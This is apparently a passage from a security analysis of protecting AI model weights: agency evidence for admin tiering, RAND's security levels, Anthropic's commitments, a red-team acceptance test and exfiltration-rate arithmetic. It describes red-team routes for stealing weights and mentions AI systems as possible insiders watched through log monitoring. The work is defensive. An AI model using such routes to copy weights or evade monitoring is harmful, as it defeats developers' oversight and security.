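None of these claims is backed by a comparison of organizations that had the controls with similar ones that did not. The closest thing to data comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, which found that intruders had gained significant privileged access, such as a domain administrator's, in most of the compromised government networks it investigated. This confirms that intruders want such accounts, but the agency doesn't say how many of the victims used dedicated workstations or how intruders fared against those workstations.

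The finding is also old. The first edition of this guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Secure Administration* (2015), already reported the same pattern and the same Sony example, according to Technology Decisions' *ACSC publishes secure administration guide*. The agency may have seen many similar cases since then, but the repeated statement alone is not evidence of them.

### How much the agencies' agreement is worth

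Agencies know about intrusions that nobody else can study. Some also break into networks themselves, so they know which defenses slow their own operators down. If they recommend the same controls year after year, they probably don't have secret evidence that the controls are useless. Australia applies its requirement for dedicated workstations to systems at every classification from unclassified to top secret, which suggests that it values them even where foreign intelligence services are the main concern.

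When several agencies sign the same paper, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent recommendations would be. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether a control works against state operators, and an agency would recommend it 90 percent of the time if it works and 50 percent of the time if it doesn't. Recommendations from six agencies that reached their views separately would raise the reader's confidence from 50 to 97 percent. If all six had relied on a single analysis, it would rise only to 64 percent.

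The agencies' advice is only partly independent. The six that signed the Active Directory paper work closely together and recommend Microsoft's model. Private firms add some independent experience. McWhirt and colleagues, writing for Mandiant, tell companies to use managed privileged access workstations and to look for external logins by privileged accounts. But like the agencies, they publish no results for the workstations, and they draw on many of the same ideas.

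The audience for the advice matters more than the borrowing. Agencies write mainly for ordinary organizations, which face far more criminals than spies. If an agency would recommend tiering to them just because it works against ransomware, it would recommend it whether or not it also worked against a state. In the example, the chance of a recommendation would then be 90 percent in both cases, and even recommendations from six independent agencies would leave the reader's estimate at 50 percent.

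After a breach, critics are also more likely to fault an agency for omitting a control that would have helped than for recommending one that took effort and made no difference. This encourages agencies to publish long lists of recommendations, so their rankings and the limits they admit are more informative than a control's inclusion on the list.

Agencies could support their advice with much better evidence without naming victims or revealing sources. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, could group the government networks it has investigated by whether they enforced separate administration along the intruder's route. It could then publish how many intruders in each group reached a domain controller and how long they took. Even 20 cases would help readers check the agency's claim that secure administration prevents or greatly delays access to privileged accounts.

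## Setting requirements for high weight-security levels

A company that trains AI models has to protect their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The company can't wait for agencies to publish better evidence before deciding how much of that protection can rest on tiering and dedicated workstations.

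### The attacker assumed at each level

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organization RAND (2024), provides a scale for setting these requirements. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are ranked by the strongest attacker each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; mass attacks with no chosen target |
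| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Individual hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Operations that the top nations can each run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations those states care about most |

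SL3 covers criminals and insiders, but gives no assurance against leading state operators. It groups criminals and insiders together because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. For example, tiering helps against a criminal who steals an administrator's account, but much less against an administrator who steals the weights.

The same state can be an SL4 or SL5 attacker, depending on how much it wants the weights. A company that claims to withstand "state actors" should therefore specify which kind of operation it means. RAND is also less confident about SL5 than SL4. It defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely" stop most standard operations, and an SL5 system as one that someone could "plausibly" claim stops most top-priority ones. In 2024, it considered SL5 not yet achievable.

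The measures RAND lists for each level are based largely on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND calls its lists benchmarks rather than a standard. Like the agencies' advice, they are informed judgment and don't measure results.

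### What the levels ask of administrators and their devices

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it. These are RAND's main requirements for access and devices:

| Level | Access and devices |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Separate accounts and devices for each user; the fewest rights the job needs; multi-factor login; a log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware login keys; a record of every sensitive action |
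| SL3 | No direct reading of the weights, except on an isolated system; no permanent access; two people approve changes to sensitive code; at most 20 people can make copies |
| SL4 | Stripped-down devices that run only approved software; hardware limits on outbound data; a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that gives access to the weights |
| SL5 | Nobody works on the system alone; weights stay in an isolated network or in devices built never to release them |

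SL3 already applies some of the logic of Tier 0 by barring machines that store weights or their encryption keys from also running less secure applications. The closest requirement to a dedicated admin workstation is at SL4, where RAND calls for devices with a far smaller attack surface than a standard operating system, such as a Chromebook, so a hardened Windows laptop might not qualify.

Some developers may not have met even SL2 everywhere. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Securing the data center does not keep the weights safe if there is another copy on a laptop.

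The most detailed later work on the top level is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data-center operators and government specialists. In that draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They thank Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit, among others.

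The design has a network with no outside connections. Inside it are "weight enclaves", more restricted areas that contain the only systems with direct access to the weights. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave, because all code must first pass testing and receive a digital signature. The AI chips decrypt the weights internally and hide them from the host, the ordinary computer they are attached to. Even someone with full administrative rights over the host should not be able to override this.

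The last requirement makes an administrator's workstation much less useful to a thief. On an ordinary server, whoever administers the host can read what it processes, so the clean source principle puts that person's workstation in Tier 0. If the chip keeps the weights from the host, the administrator no longer controls them. However, the chip's manufacturer remains in Tier 0 because its signed firmware enforces the separation, and so do the people and systems that sign code for the enclave.

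Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that the isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. They also warn that an intruder might combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would release alone.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary controls to existing government baselines, so its focus on hardware is not an argument against dedicated workstations.

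### What Anthropic promises and which attackers it leaves out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties its security commitments to what its models can do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, commits it to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic tested whether ASL-3's security measures strongly protected model weights from theft by "non-state attackers." When it first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, it also described the measures as protection against non-state actors.

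The promise therefore does not cover state operators. It is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale, although that does not mean Anthropic meets every SL3 requirement.

The policy recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for more dangerous models, including those that could replace a company's entire research staff or stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

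SL4 may also be too low for a model that can automate AI research. A state would have good reason to make stealing such a model a top priority, which calls for SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues name a company approaching that point as a primary use for their standard. Some of the models most worth stealing may never be on sale, which makes theft more attractive because rivals can't rent them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had a model it did not plan to release externally.

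*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that no private company can reach SL5 without the government. Each further layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company has started two ambitious security research projects, but the public version leaves out details of the company's current protections so as not to help attackers. That precaution is sensible, but it means only an assessor with inside access could judge how complete those protections are.

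### Requirements that tiering can and cannot meet

Evidence from intrusions and red-team tests supports using tiering to reduce how many people and machines can control the weights. Most of the other requirements need a different kind of control.

| Requirement | What tiering and dedicated workstations add | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can administer machines that hold weights | Most of it | A complete list of what controls those machines |
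| Two people approve each copy or sensitive change | A clean device for each of them | A system that refuses a single approval |
| Authorized users cannot copy the weights | Nothing | An interface that returns answers but never the weights |
| Weights can leave only very slowly | Nothing | A hardware limit on outbound data |
| The host computer cannot read the weights | Nothing | Chips that decrypt the weights internally |
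| Outsiders have no network path to the weights | Separate administration, which is a start | A physically isolated network |

Two-person approval depends on other controls. If the same management software controls both approvers' computers, an intruder who takes over that software, as CISA's red teams did, may be able to act as both people. RAND's 24-hour wait at SL4 stops an intruder who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight, but it works only if someone else reviews the change before it takes effect.

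RAND also asks for independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A company should count tiering, dedicated workstations and a jump server as one layer if all three rely on the same Active Directory to check logins, because an intruder who controls the directory may defeat them together.

If four independent layers each have a 20 percent chance of failing, all four fail together 0.16 percent of the time. If three of them depend on one directory that has a 20 percent chance of failing, all four fail together at least 4 percent of the time, which is at least 25 times as often.

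### An acceptance test for an assessor

The test proposed earlier for full tiering uses an independent referee and gives the testers leg-ups so they don't have to wait as long. An assessor can adapt it to model weights by changing the inventory, the starting points and the objectives.

**Inventory.** The company lists everything that can control a machine holding weights. The list should cover:

- administrators' accounts and workstations
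- management software, including cloud services that manage devices
- the systems that check logins, sign code, schedule jobs and make backups
- network equipment, chip firmware and suppliers with remote access
- AI agents that can change code or settings.

The assessor makes a second list of systems without seeing the company's list. The overlap between the two lists is used to estimate how many systems both have missed. If the company finds 30 systems, the assessor finds 24 and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36. Together the lists contain 34 systems, so about two are probably still missing. This method assumes the two searches are independent. Systems that are hard for everyone to find make the estimate too low, so the assessor should treat the result as a minimum.

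The assessor also searches for copies of the weights outside the approved machines. Any readable copy found outside them is a failure, however well the company protects its other copies.

One red team starts on a dedicated admin workstation while an administrator is logged in. Another starts inside the management software and can change every computer that software manages. From SL4 upward, a third starts on a machine that holds weights and tries to get data out. RAND recommends testing this both by hand and with automated software.

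Giving the teams this much follows from RAND's rule about independent layers. If the company claims that its other layers would hold after an intruder took over a workstation, the assessor should test them from a compromised workstation. Giving the teams this help also makes an SL5 test possible. No private team can match 1,000 experts with a billion dollars, but a referee can give a small team what those experts might achieve.

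The teams get six months, longer than the typical espionage intruder in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed. They try to copy a decoy file with the same size and protection as the weights, so no real weights leave the building. They also try to get a copy approved by only one person, and to change the code that controls access to the weights. At SL4, RAND wants testers with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

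The assessor grades each attempt by the four outcomes. If a team never tried to get past a control, the company gets no credit for that control.

| Outcome | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | A technical control refused the attempt and recorded it | The control held only because a person happened to notice, or time ran out |
| Confined | The area the team controlled had no readable weights and no power to approve copies | The area included a copy, or both approvers' devices |
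| Delayed | Defenders found and removed the team during the delay | The team reached its objective later, unnoticed |
| Exposed | Defenders removed the team before it took more than an agreed share of the decoy | Nobody acted on the alert in time |

Some signs of paper-only coverage appear before any testing starts:

- A written rule forbids certain logins, but no machine refuses them.
- An administrator can switch off the two-person rule or bypass it in an emergency, and nobody reviews such cases.
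- The ordinary management software also controls the dedicated workstations.
- The Tier 0 list has no date, or some systems on it have no named owner.
- The company cannot produce a single recent record of a refused login.

A failure in this test is more informative than a pass, because a team that succeeds half the time will still be stopped twice in a row in one case out of four. Attackers with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would be stopped ten times in a row 35 percent of the time. The assessor can report that skilled teams found no way through under stated conditions, but can't certify that a state operator would also be stopped.

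### An example with a one-terabyte model

A hypothetical AI company has a model whose weights take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A thief may not need all of them, because a copy with less precise numbers can still work well, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full size, which here is 100 GB. The company and its assessor agree that losing up to 1 GB, or 1 percent of that 100 GB, is tolerable. RAND thinks such a small share may be useless to a thief, but warns that this could change.

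The amount a thief can take is the outbound rate multiplied by the time until defenders notice and cut off access. In the test, the team inside the management software goes unnoticed for 20 days. The table compares limits based on RAND's illustrative figures.

| Limit on outbound data | Most the team can take in 20 days | Time to take 100 GB | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's quota of 1 GB a month | 1 GB | About 8 years | Barely passes |
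| The quotas of all 50 researchers | 50 GB | About 2 months | Fails |
| Hardware limit of 50 GB a year (5% of full size) | 2.7 GB | 2 years | Fails |
| Hardware limit of 5 GB a year (5% of useful size) | 0.3 GB | 20 years | Passes |

A quota for each researcher works well against one dishonest researcher, but not against an intruder who controls the software that manages all 50 researchers' computers, because that intruder can use every quota. Tiering could keep the intruder out of the management software. The hardware limit still works if tiering fails, so the company should rely on the hardware limit for the guarantee and use tiering to reduce the chance of needing it.

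Shared management can weaken even the hardware limit. Suppose the company keeps copies of the weights at ten sites, each with its own limit of 50 GB a year. An intruder who controls all ten could take a different part of the weights from each and collect 100 GB in about 73 days. The company needs either a limit for all sites combined or separate administration at each one.

Tight limits also restrict legitimate use, and RAND's experts debated whether companies could accept them. A limit of 50 GB a year lets out about 137 MB a day, which is roughly 23 million words of plain text, or 23 words for each of a million customers. A limit this tight is realistic only for a model used inside the company. For that case, Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by sending out summarized results without the model's intermediate reasoning.

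For public services, RAND proposed sealed devices that run the model and release only its answers. In 2024 it knew of no working version.

### Raising costs when AI lowers them

Tiering, as the agencies describe it, mostly increases the effort an attack takes, and AI can now supply much of that effort. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. In its cases, a politically motivated hacker, several individuals seeking money and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop reports that the cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations.

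In June 2026, Anthropic described how the most dangerous users build systems that let a model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. Many of these behaviors were not yet in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods, so an assessor who plans a test from it should add an AI-run attack.

All these cases come from one company's observations of how people misuse its own models. They show that attacks take less work with AI, but not how often such attacks get past tiering. A state that runs its own models would not appear in them.

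As attacks require fewer resources, a promise to stop only non-state attackers becomes harder to keep, because it depends on those attackers being weaker than states. If one criminal can do what used to take a skilled team, keeping the same promise requires better security every year. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, similarly expects AI to make less-resourced attackers more dangerous. The company should therefore date its security level and repeat the test as AI models improve.

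The price of an attack was already a poor measure of safety against state operators. RAND gives the example of a usable web browser flaw estimated to cost $500,000. A state that has found or bought the flaw can reuse it for very little.

AI shortens the work in an attack much more than the waiting. If an intruder needs 60 days to find a system missing from the Tier 0 list and then waits 40 days for an administrator to log in to it, AI that works ten times as fast cuts the search to 6 days but doesn't shorten the wait, so the total falls from 100 days to 46. Taking 100 GB through a hardware limit of 50 GB a year still takes two years. Controls that only make a path harder to find lose the most value. A domain controller that refuses logins from unlisted machines loses less, unless AI also finds a flaw in it.

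RAND warns that a limit on outbound data may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The limit also does little to protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. Dedicated workstations may matter more for such secrets, because a thief only needs to read them.

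Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders, including AI systems. In the earlier example, staff had time to check only one alert in ten. An AI system that read every alert and recognized half of the real attacks would raise the chance of catching a particular attack from 10 to 50 percent. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The monitoring system would also need to be on the Tier 0 list if it could change accounts or settings.

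AI developers can also watch for attackers who use their models, and CyberScoop reports that Anthropic said it had disrupted such operations. Developers lose this defense once someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model where they can't monitor it. The stolen model may also be a powerful tool for further attacks. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.
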